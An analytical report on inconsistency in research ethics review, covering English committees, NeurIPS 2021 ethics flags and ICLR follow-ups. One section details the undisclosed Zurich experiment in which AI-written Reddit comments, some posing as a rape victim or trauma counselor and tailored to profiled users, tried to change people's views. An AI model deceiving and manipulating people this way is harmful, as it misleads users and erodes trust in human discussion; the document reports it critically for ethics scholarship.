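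Local differences do little to justify the disagreements among English committees. WHEAT was going to run in neonatal units all over the UK, and none of the three committees that refused it gave a reason specific to its own area. Differences in values are a much stronger justification. Reasonable committees could disagree about whether a parent's silence can count as consent, and about whether a study should involve vulnerable mothers in order to help people like them. These moral questions account for most of the split over WHEAT and part of the one in exercise 20.

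Exercise 19 is harder to excuse this way. The committees that refused the herbal medicine trial may have had different values from those that didn't, but their minutes do not show this, and an outsider could not distinguish it from carelessness. The fair process argument has a similar problem, since it is hard to call a process fair if researchers cannot tell why they were refused. Allen thinks hidden reasons are the real fault and suggests opening boards' decisions to public comment.

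In *The job of ‘ethics committees’* (2018, first published online in 2015), Moore and Donnelly distinguish between checking that a proposal is consistent with an established code and judging whether it is ethically acceptable. They argue that committees should do only the checking, on grounds of practicality, publicity and the separation of powers. Researchers could read the code before submitting a proposal, and the people who wrote the rules would not be the ones applying them. We could then demand that committees apply the same rule in the same way without demanding that they share the same moral views.

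Committees also disagree about rules, and neither Moore and Donnelly's argument nor the one about values excuses that. In exercise 19, committees interpreted the word "storage" in the Human Tissue Act differently, and they cannot all have been right about what the law means. In Angell's study, one committee declared two applications outside its remit, while the other two committees reviewed both. The reports on exercises 14 to 18 also record that committees made no explicit reference to HRA guidance, even though guidance existed on the topics in question, as Trace and Kolstoe found. This is not encouraging, although a committee can follow guidance without citing it.

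Moore and Donnelly's view implies that the three committees should not have refused the WHEAT trial if no rule prohibited opting out, however strongly they felt about consent. Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on opting out, which suggests that the existing rules did not settle the question. The authority that left the rules unclear would then be partly at fault for the refusals. The same reasoning counts against many of the smaller demands about information sheets, unless a rule required the change.

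Critics reply that committees cannot rely on a code alone. *The goodness of ethics in research ethics review* points out that regulations are general while proposals are specific, so what the rules require can conflict with what is ethical. Trace and Kolstoe think committees must also judge a study's scientific design and its researchers' competence, because some badly designed studies reach committees and nobody else would stop them. Under national guidance, additional scientific review is not the committees' task. Moore and Donnelly's view therefore makes disagreements between committees over design hard to excuse, but Trace and Kolstoe would attribute at least some of them to committees doing necessary work with too little expertise.

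*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) compares the problem to criminal sentencing. A fixed formula would produce more consistent decisions than discretion does, but it would leave out many morally relevant facts that discretion can take into account. The article favors discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency. I find this persuasive for questions like opting out, but it doesn't justify misreading a statute.

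Making committees more consistent could make them less independent. The HRA exists partly to streamline the regulation of research. If it told committees how to weigh risks against benefits, it would in effect be deciding many of their cases, and the committees would find it harder to refuse a study that the HRA wanted to go ahead.

Evidence can sometimes narrow a disagreement about values. WHEAT later went ahead as a pilot (Gale, Modi and colleagues, 2019, *The WHEAT pilot trial*). Research by Jenny McLeish and others on opt-out consent in a neonatal trial found that parents cared most about having the right to decide and did not think opt-out consent undermined it. By one point in neoGASTRIC, another trial involving newborn babies, 152 of the 2,043 parents approached had opted out, according to the NPEU, an Oxford research unit that studies the care of mothers and babies. This suggests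 that some parents understand they can refuse, but it would not satisfy a committee that believes consent requires an explicit yes.

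## A university committee and the secret AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

In 2024, a faculty committee at the University of Zurich reviewed a project that involved chatbots in online forums. Unlike an English research ethics committee reviewing a medical study, it could not stop the project by refusing it. The researchers then posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a large discussion site, without telling the people they were arguing with. The public learned of the experiment in April 2025.

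### What the researchers did

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". The forum does not allow bots or undisclosed AI-written comments.

The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automatic system. It assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

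- generic, where the AI saw only the post;
- personalized, where a second AI first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation; or
- community-aligned, where the researchers had trained the AI on comments that had earned deltas.

The system wrote 16 possible replies, picked one in a knockout tournament judged by another AI, and waited at least ten minutes before posting it. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

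Some comments included an invented life story. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators (the CMV Mod Team) list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the profiling AI that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

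The experiment ran for four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, and the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts, lost 21 to shadow bans within two weeks, and posted about 10 to 15 times a day with the other 13. If that rate is for all 13 accounts together, the total over four months is between 1,200 and 1,800 comments, which fits the moderators' figure.

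The draft reports that personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although that total may include follow-up replies. The AI could also invent personal experiences to suit its argument, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its reasoning from the effect of its invented experiences. These weaknesses also matter for the ethics, because the university later defended the study by pointing to its insights.

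### What the committee advised

Swiss law requires outside approval only for some research on people. The Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and functioning of the human body, and studies within its scope need approval from a cantonal committee. Research on political argument normally falls outside the act.

The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) has each faculty offer its own review of such research. Although the policy states that deceiving people or studying them without their knowledge can harm them, it largely leaves the project's manager to decide whether to request a review. Funders and publishers often require a review.

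The University of Zurich's rules for the faculty committee (*Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich*, 2020) require at least seven members. Most are professors in the faculty whose research they review, and at least one comes from outside it. The committee can give a positive opinion, a negative one, or a positive one with conditions. The rules provide no way to stop researchers who ignore its opinion.

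The researchers applied in April 2024 with a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debates about values, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The project had four parts, and Swissinfo reports that only one of them used AI bots. (A copy of The Atlantic's report in the AI Incident Database has the committee hearing of the study only the month before. That is probably a mistake, since the approval number the researchers quoted was 24.04.01.)

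The committee warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments are "not legally binding" and that the researchers are responsible for their own projects.

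The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not post them secretly and still comply fully with its rules. To follow the committee's advice, they would have had to tell the users, find a forum with different rules or drop the study. The committee may not have known which forum they would use, since the university describes the proposal as covering "online forums and subreddits". But it had objected to something the design depended on, and the researchers could treat that objection as optional.

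The researchers described the review very differently from the university. They wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and later told Reddit users that the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. Both accounts could be accurate. If the committee gave a positive opinion with conditions, the researchers could call the study approved and the university could point to the conditions. The statement that 404 Media quotes doesn't specify which opinion the committee gave. Either way, the researchers had an approval number they could show a journal, even though they hadn't followed the committee's advice.

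### A change without a second review

According to the moderators, the committee had authorized "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee. The draft mentions no switch and describes the three treatments as applying to every post, so the researchers may have changed their plan before collecting any of the data they analyzed. Either way, if the moderators are right, the committee never reviewed the profiling of users.

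The committee's rules made this easy. Researchers can submit a group application for several related studies and describe each in only as much detail as they have at the time. They should apply again if a change of plan means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to an ethics checklist question they had answered "no" before.

The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022) is a version of that checklist, apparently an earlier one from Zurich. Its questions include whether people will take part without knowing it and whether the researchers will deceive them. If the Reddit study was secret from the start, both answers were already "yes", and adding personal profiles would not have changed them. The question closest to profiling is whether participants "will be asked to disclose" sensitive information such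 as political preferences. The Reddit researchers had an AI guess such information instead of asking participants for it.

The researchers could arguably have followed the rule and still avoided a second review, because the rule covers changes that introduce a new kind of risk but does not always cover changes that make an existing risk much worse.

### The complaint and the abandoned paper

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologize, review how it had approved the study and advise against publication. The chair of the ethics committee answered them, so the committee handled a complaint about its own review of the study.

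The chair reported that the case had been carefully investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and the university argued in its reply that doing so would be disproportionate because the study was important and its risks were "minimal".

The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on April 26. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. By April 30, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that the draft's public link had stopped working by then. The timing suggests that publicity and the threat of legal action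 stopped publication when the committee could not, though the researchers may have had other reasons.

The three parties still disagreed about most of what had happened:

| | University | Researchers | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the review | Recommendations that did not bind | The committee approved the approach | Not a robust review |
| Telling users | Inform them as much as possible | The study needed people who were unaware | Researchers should ask moderators first; these moderators would have refused |
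| Harm | Minimal risk | Little harm, since a person checked every comment | Manipulation of users and damage to the forum |
| Publication | At first defended it, then reported the researchers' decision not to publish | At first wanted to publish, then decided not to | Opposed throughout |

The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them may behave differently, and someone running a real propaganda campaign would not warn them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. That method is safer, but it can't show whether a person in a live discussion would change their mind.

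The researchers' argument is about the value of the study, but much of the criticism was about consent. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so they must be told about even low risks. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, was more open to deception. She told The Washington Post that high social value can justify it, but she also thought researchers should engage with communities when planning a study.

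The university's claim of minimal risk is also open to doubt because its example of harm was trauma, which happens to individuals. A committee that looks only for injured participants would miss damage to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about such damage. The forum may not work if its members can no longer trust that they are talking to people, even if no single comment upset anyone.

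### The rules in 2026

The University of Zurich promised a stricter process in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. Its latest checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), partly fulfills that promise. It includes a question, absent from the 2022 version, about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. According to its notes, respecting those norms often means working with the community's representatives.

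But the notes also allow researchers to depart from local rules if they carefully weigh and justify doing so, which is weaker than the committee's 2024 advice. A "yes" on the checklist now makes an application "recommended", whereas it was mandatory in the 2022 version. It is unclear whether the university made that change before or after the Reddit experiment.

The committee's guidance to applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), is firmer about deception. Researchers must explain it to participants immediately after collecting the data, and if they collected the data covertly, they must also obtain written consent to use it. Another team that wanted to argue secretly with hundreds of pseudonymous Reddit users would find these requirements very hard to meet. The guidance still lets researchers judge whether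 a change of plan requires a new application.

### The Linux kernel study

The University of Minnesota had a similar scandal in 2021, but the issue for its review board was whether the study involved human subjects at all. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could sneak security flaws into open-source software, using the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Kernel maintainers review proposed changes, called patches, by email. According to a report by Linux's Technical Advisory Board, quoted in Machek (2021), Minnesota researchers used false identities to send developers flawed patches in August 2020.

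The researchers ran the experiment before they consulted their university's IRB, according to David Wheeler's 2021 post on a security mailing list. They reported that the board then found the study was not human research and gave them an exemption letter. Strictly, these are different findings, because an exempt study does have human subjects. Neither would have required the full board to discuss the deception, and a refusal would have come too late to prevent the deception.

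Wu and Lu were testing whether the people who check code could be fooled. A defender of the board could read "about" narrowly in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject and argue that the researchers learned about the checking process, not about the people who carry it out. But that process consists of people reading emails and deciding whether to trust them.

Four researchers complained to the chairs of the IEEE security conference in November 2020. One of them later argued, in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), that it is unethical for an experiment to harm people without their consent, even by wasting their time. This is a good argument against the study, but weaker evidence that the board misunderstood what it was responsible for reviewing. A study can waste people's time without meeting the Common Rule's definition of human subjects research.

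In April 2021, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned all contributions from the University of Minnesota, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021). The immediate cause was a buggy patch from another Minnesota developer, which made kernel developers wrongly suspect that the experiment was continuing, as destinyland explains in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. They still had to recheck the university's earlier contributions. According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department stopped the research and apologized for the extra work its "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

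Zurich's committee recognized a problem with the Reddit study but lacked the power to make the researchers fix it. Minnesota's board had the power to refuse studies submitted in time, but it decided that the study it reviewed was outside its remit. Only one board reviewed each study, so we can't tell from either case how often boards disagree.

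## The same papers before two NeurIPS committees in 2021

In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two committees that reviewed them independently. The organizers mainly wanted to know how often the committees would accept the same papers. Technical reviewers could also put an ethics flag on a paper, so we can compare the committees' flags.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counts only two experiments that directly measured how a conference's decisions change when its reviewers change. Both took place at NeurIPS. The first was in 2014, six years before the conference introduced ethics review, so the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment are the best evidence on whether a second committee would have raised ethical concerns about the same research.

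### From a ticked box to a decision

A typical paper at NeurIPS 2021 had four technical reviewers, by Huang's count of the public reviews, and an area chair who oversaw them. A reviewer flagged a paper by ticking a box on the review form, and could also pick the kind of expertise the paper needed, such as privacy or legal compliance. One flag was enough. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe what happened next:

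1. An algorithm assigned the paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, matching their expertise to the concern and limiting how many papers any one of them received.
2. The ethics reviewers wrote their reviews and joined the discussion with the authors and the technical reviewers.
3. The area chair considered the ethics reviews together with the technical ones.
4. In a few serious cases, the chairs of the ethics review and the program chairs discussed the paper and made the final decision.

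In 2021, NeurIPS began sending flagged papers to ethics reviewers even if they had little chance of acceptance, because the organizers wanted every author to benefit from the advice. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), the conference could also now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. The organizers still described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

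Reviewers also had public guidelines for the first time. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) expected people to disagree about how severe some issues were and thought this could be productive. That is reasonable when two ethics reviewers are discussing a paper, but less so when reviewers are deciding whether to flag one, because a paper that nobody flags usually doesn't get that discussion.

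### Three flags in common

One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists.

| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees flagged almost the same number of papers, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think they were applying the same standard. Raw agreement is high because neither committee flagged 840 of the papers, but kappa is low:

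- Raw agreement = (3 + 840) / 882 = 95.6%
- Chance agreement = (23/882 × 22/882) + (859/882 × 860/882) = 95.0%
- Kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = about 0.11

If both committees had flagged papers at random, we would expect about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) to be flagged by both. An overlap of three or more would happen only about 2% of the time. The flags therefore probably contain some information, but not much. Of the papers the first committee flagged, 87% would have received no flag if only the second had reviewed them.

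These figures are rough because they depend on only three papers. The second committee flagged 3 of the 23 papers the first committee flagged, or 13%, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 3% to 34%. If the totals stayed the same, kappa would be roughly zero at the low end and 0.33 at the high end. The committees might have agreed no more than they would by chance, or about as well as reviewers usually agree on whether to accept a paper.

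Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. They flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, and only eight of those were flagged by more than one reviewer. With four reviewers per paper, random flagging at the same rate would have produced about three such papers. This comparison is weaker than the one between committees, because a reviewer who knew that a colleague had already flagged a paper had no reason to flag it again. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, where only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern in most of the 25 review histories studied.

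### Missed problems or false alarms

The overlap may be low because the committees missed most of the papers with ethical problems, or because most of their flags were mistakes.

If every flag was correct, we can estimate the number of problem papers with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and check what share is marked. If the share is small, the lake must hold many fish that the first catch missed.

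Here, the first committee marked 23 papers by flagging them. The second committee flagged 22 papers, including 3 of those 23, which suggests that it catches about 13% of problem papers. If its 22 papers are 13% of all the problem papers, there were 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169. A standard correction for small samples lowers this estimate to (24 × 23 / 4) − 1 = 137.

By this estimate, between 16% and 19% of the papers had an ethical problem, and the two committees together flagged less than a third of those. If the rest of the conference was similar, about 1,400 to 1,700 submissions had a problem and reviewers flagged 265. The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between the two formulas. Given the confidence interval for the overlap, anywhere from 65 to 800 of the 882 papers could have had a problem.

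Now suppose that only three of the 882 papers had a real problem, so obvious that both committees flagged all three, and that the first committee also flagged 20 harmless papers at random and the second flagged 19. Those two random sets would share about 0.4 papers on average, so we would expect the committees to have three or four flagged papers in common, which is consistent with the three they actually had.

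So the same overlap could come from a conference with 169 problem papers, where each committee missed nearly all of them, or from one with three problem papers, where neither committee missed any. Kappa is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the same four numbers. To distinguish them, we need to know which papers, flagged or unflagged, really had problems.

Capture-recapture also assumes that every problem paper is equally easy to spot, which is unlikely. A paper on training a face recognition system will worry more reviewers than one that uses a dubious dataset without comment. If both committees tend to notice the same obvious cases, their flags will overlap more, and the method will underestimate the number of problem papers. Mistaken flags have the opposite effect and push the estimate up.

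### What the ethics reviewers found

NeurIPS meant each flagged paper to have two ethics reviews, and 202 did. For 61% of these, at least one reviewer ticked a box to indicate that the paper had no ethical issue. The other reviewer disagreed in 42% of those cases and agreed in the remaining 58%.

If an unticked box means that the reviewer did see an issue, the pairs divide like this:

- Both saw no issue: 0.61 × 0.58 = 35%
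- They split: 0.61 × 0.42 = 26%
- Both saw an issue: 1 − 0.61 = 39%

Raw agreement is therefore 74%. The two answers were about equally common, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is about 0.49. With 202 papers, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.37 to 0.61.

Two ethics reviewers thus agreed much more about a flagged paper than two committees did about which papers to flag, probably in part because the ethics reviewers had an easier task. Somebody had already picked out the paper and often named a concern, whereas a technical reviewer had to notice the problem while also checking the mathematics and experiments. The two ethics reviewers also took part in the same discussion, so one may have read the other's opinion before finishing their own.

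They agreed less about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had.

| Question about a flagged paper | Both yes | Split | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have an ethical issue? | 39% | 26% | 35% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Did the authors acknowledge the issue? | 18% | 35% | 47% | 65% | 0.23 |

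The second row is less trustworthy, because reviewers do not seem to have used the boxes consistently. Both reviewers saw no issue in 35% of the papers, but there were only 18% where neither marked an issue as unacknowledged. So in at least 17% of the papers, both reviewers saw no issue, yet at least one indicated that the authors had failed to acknowledge one. Some reviewers may have left the "acknowledged" box empty because there was no issue to acknowledge, in which case the kappa of 0.23 partly measures how reviewers filled in the form.

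Some of the disagreement may also come from how much each reviewer read. NeurIPS did not require ethics reviewers to read the whole paper, and many found they couldn't judge the authors' discussion of ethics without doing so. Liu and colleagues found that about a fifth of the accepted papers that discussed their effects on society did so only in the appendix. A reviewer who read only the main text of one of these papers would have concluded that the authors had ignored the subject.

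### Why two careful reviewers can split

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In 14 of them, the reviewer described the paper's problem as part of a larger problem across its whole field. Reviewers disagreed about what this implied.

For example, one paper was about a type of image generator that people could misuse. A reviewer pointed out that the danger was not unique to this method and did not think it should prevent acceptance. A reviewer of a different paper on generating images also thought the ethical issues came from the general topic and not from the paper's own algorithm, but concluded that the paper still raised them, since work that advances a field "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem".

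Two reviewers who held these views could agree on every fact about a paper and still tick different boxes. Better guidance could settle whether a problem shared by a whole field counts as an issue for each paper in it. I think it should, because otherwise a bad practice could go unexamined just because it is common. That wouldn't require the conference to reject every such paper, and the reviewer of the first image generator may have been right about acceptance.

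Ethics reviewers also responded differently to the use of questionable datasets. One defended a paper's use of two questionable image collections because they were reasonably established, and thought it unfair to hold one set of authors responsible for them. Another asked a different team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had withdrawn. The team agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier conference paper had.

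### What this reveals about the flags

The ethics reviews show that neither explanation accounts for all the flags. If nearly all the flags had been mistakes, the ethics reviewers should have dismissed most of the flagged papers, but both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of cases. The flags can't all have been correct either, since neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of cases.

Bengio and colleagues describe two common kinds of false alarm. Some technical reviewers flagged papers they simply disliked, for example because the results were presented badly. Others flagged plagiarism, which they should have reported to the program chairs. The conference was partly to blame, since its form listed plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue. Reviewers chose the category that included plagiarism for 47 papers, more than they flagged for discrimination and bias. False alarms continued the next year,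 when Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent issue in 103 of the 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing a category.

We can use the ethics reviewers' verdicts to adjust the capture-recapture estimate. Both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of the papers, and at least one did in 65%. If the same shares apply to the experiment, each committee correctly flagged between 9 and 15 papers. If all three papers that both committees flagged had real problems, the simpler formula gives between about 26 and 71 problem papers instead of 169. Each committee would still have missed at least two-thirds of them. If only two of the three did, the estimate would be 50% higher.

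The program chairs also found direct evidence that reviewers missed problems. Late in the process, they searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that should have had an ethics flag but didn't. Bengio and colleagues don't report how many, so we can't calculate how often reviewers missed problems. The search could also miss problems that have no distinctive vocabulary, such as collecting people's private messages without consent.

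I think both explanations are partly right and that missed problems matter more. A false alarm takes two ethics reviewers some time and worries the authors a little, but the ethics reviewers can correct it. When a committee misses a problem, nobody looks at the paper again unless it happens to turn up in a keyword search.

NeurIPS could settle the question by sending some unflagged papers to ethics reviewers without telling them which papers had flags. If 137 to 169 of the 882 papers really had problems, 11 to 15 of every 100 papers that neither committee flagged would have one. If most flags are noise, almost none of the unflagged papers would. Giving 100 unflagged papers two reviews each would take 200 ethics reviews, less than half of the at least 452 that the conference collected in 2021.

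### Are flags less consistent than other decisions?

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees also disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers. One committee recommended accepting 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, so 203 papers had the support of only one committee. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run its review again with different people.

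The results were very similar in 2014, when the conference was much smaller. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly selected 170 of the 1,678 submissions and divided the reviewers into two committees. Four papers dropped out. Both committees accepted 22 of the remaining 166 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, according to Huang.

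The table compares these decisions with the ethics flags. It also includes the papers that each 2021 committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight", an honor that NeurIPS gives to a small share of accepted papers.

| Decision | One committee chose | The other chose | In common | Expected in common by chance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics flag, 2021 | 23 | 22 | 3 | 0.6 | 95.6% | 0.11 |
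| Talk or spotlight, 2021 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 | 94.6% | 0.08 |
| Acceptance, 2021 | 206 | 195 | 99 | 46 | 77.0% | 0.34 |
| Acceptance, 2014 | 44 | 43 | 22 | 11 | 74.1% | 0.33 |

Raw agreement would rank the consistency of these decisions in almost exactly the wrong order, because it doesn't correct for chance. Measured by kappa, which does, the committees agreed more about acceptance than about ethics. But they agreed no more about which papers were outstanding than about which were ethically troubling, even though technical reviewers are trained to judge quality. Reviewers' ignorance of ethics therefore doesn't entirely explain the low agreement on flags.

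Choosing a few papers out of hundreds consistently is hard, whatever the criterion, because small differences in judgment decide which papers are chosen when reviewers pick only the top 3%. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Ethics flags are as rare as spotlights, and reviewers got much less guidance on flags than on quality.

Flags look more consistent than acceptances when we compare relative likelihoods. The second committee was about six times as likely to flag a paper if the first had flagged it (13%, compared with 2%), and about three and a half times as likely to accept a paper if the first had accepted it (48%, compared with 14%). The committees shared only three flags, too few to prove that flags are more informative than acceptances, but the result does suggest that a flag is worth investigating even though a second committee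 would probably not have raised it.

Authors withdrew some of the 882 papers before a decision, and excluding them raises the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 26.6%, according to Huang. Huang also used public scores to simulate pairs of committees at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend in how often they disagreed. So there is little sign that decisions have become more arbitrary as conferences have grown, although a simulation is weaker evidence than an experiment.

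For acceptance decisions, researchers can also look for signs of whether the committees were right. When the organizers of the 2014 experiment traced the papers seven years later, the reviewers' quality scores correlated with citation counts for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. The organizers concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but ethics review has no measure even that good. If an unflagged paper later helps someone build a surveillance system, the paper's readers may never find out.

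### What the flags changed

Few flags affected whether a paper got in. The chairs accepted eight papers on the condition of specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they judged that its authors could not make the necessary changes by the final-version deadline. The datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the ethics review late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

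The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. Most of the difference probably has causes other than the flags, because the chairs report only one rejection in the main track on ethical grounds. Some reviewers also flagged papers because they disliked them, and those papers would have done badly anyway.

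Liu and colleagues found that two-thirds of the public ethics reviews recommended adding something to the paper, such as a paragraph on misuse or more details about the data, while 6% recommended taking something out. By their account, NeurIPS only checked whether authors had followed the advice when acceptance depended on it.

The public reviews are also an unrepresentative sample. They cover every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. The papers that worried ethics reviewers most could be among the rejected ones. Only one paper in the public set had ethics reviews from both committees in the experiment, so outsiders can't usefully compare the reasons the two committees gave.

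The nine main-track papers whose acceptance depended on ethics first had to come to the chairs' attention. If they were no easier to spot than other flagged papers, a second committee would have flagged only one or two of them. The worst problems may be easier to notice, and the keyword searches might have caught some of the rest. Still, it is uncertain whether other reviewers would have raised the issue with the one paper that NeurIPS rejected for ethical reasons.

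## Ethics flags at conferences and what authors do about them

Conferences reject most flagged papers, usually for technical reasons, and the authors often send them to another conference. Nishi and colleagues followed such papers to find out whether the authors had done anything about the ethical concern. They studied ICLR because it publishes the reviews of every submission. NeurIPS and ICML, the other two large machine learning conferences, release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

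### What authors changed after a flag

The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged submissions rose about tenfold, from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but their share of all submissions rose much less because ICLR also grew a great deal.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a public index for later versions, using authors' names and words from the abstract as well as titles, because authors often rename a paper. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601, read each alongside the flagged paper, and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project. For each match, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

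| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing they could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Changes to the research are changes to its methods, which include the data, models and experiments, or to its procedures, which include consent, oversight and access to the data. If a reviewer worried that a dataset exposed people's identities, removing the names would count as a change to the research, while adding a paragraph about privacy would count as a change in wording. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had a change to the research.

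The study did not assess how many of the flags deserved a response, so it is unclear whether 17% is low. At NeurIPS 2021, neither ethics reviewer saw an issue in 35% of flagged papers. If the same was true here, about 156 of the 446 papers needed no change, and the 76 would be 26% of the remaining 290.

Changing a paper's wording is sometimes the right remedy, and most of the public ethics reviews at NeurIPS 2021 asked for added text. If we count the 153 reworded papers as responses, 51% of the authors acted on the concern.

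Four researchers assigned the categories and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed, a weakness shared with earlier studies of review boards. Some changes are also hard to interpret. A new sentence about IRB approval could mean that the authors went to a board after the flag, or that they already had approval and forgot to mention it. Of the 25 cases the researchers read more closely, chosen to cover a range of outcomes, six involved practices that predated the flag.

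The study's most serious limit is that it cannot count abandoned projects. A flag has its best result when a reviewer persuades an author to drop a dangerous project, and the study would miss that. The researchers found no later version of 1,411 papers. If the authors dropped all of them because of the flag, flags changed or stopped 80% of the rejected projects. If no author did, the figure could be as low as 4%. Neither extreme is plausible. Authors probably give up on most papers for technical reasons, and 44% of the flags date from 2026, so many authors had not had time to publish a new version.

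### Concessions that disappear

In the 25 cases, authors often conceded part of the criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left the concession out of the next version of the paper. The researchers invited an author from each case to an interview, and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000 people for a new round of annotation, but still thought the main criticism was about presentation. The third barely changed the methods or results and compared review to a "coin flip". Three volunteers can't represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers, but their attitude fits what most of those authors did.

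Resubmitting the paper unchanged is also a reasonable response to inconsistent reviewing. Usually only one reviewer on a panel raises the ethical concern, and the next conference will have a different panel. If new panels overlap as little as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, an author who changes nothing has about a one in eight chance of facing another flag, while fixing the research could take months. An author who thinks the flag was mistaken has even less reason to make changes, since most of the panel apparently saw no problem.

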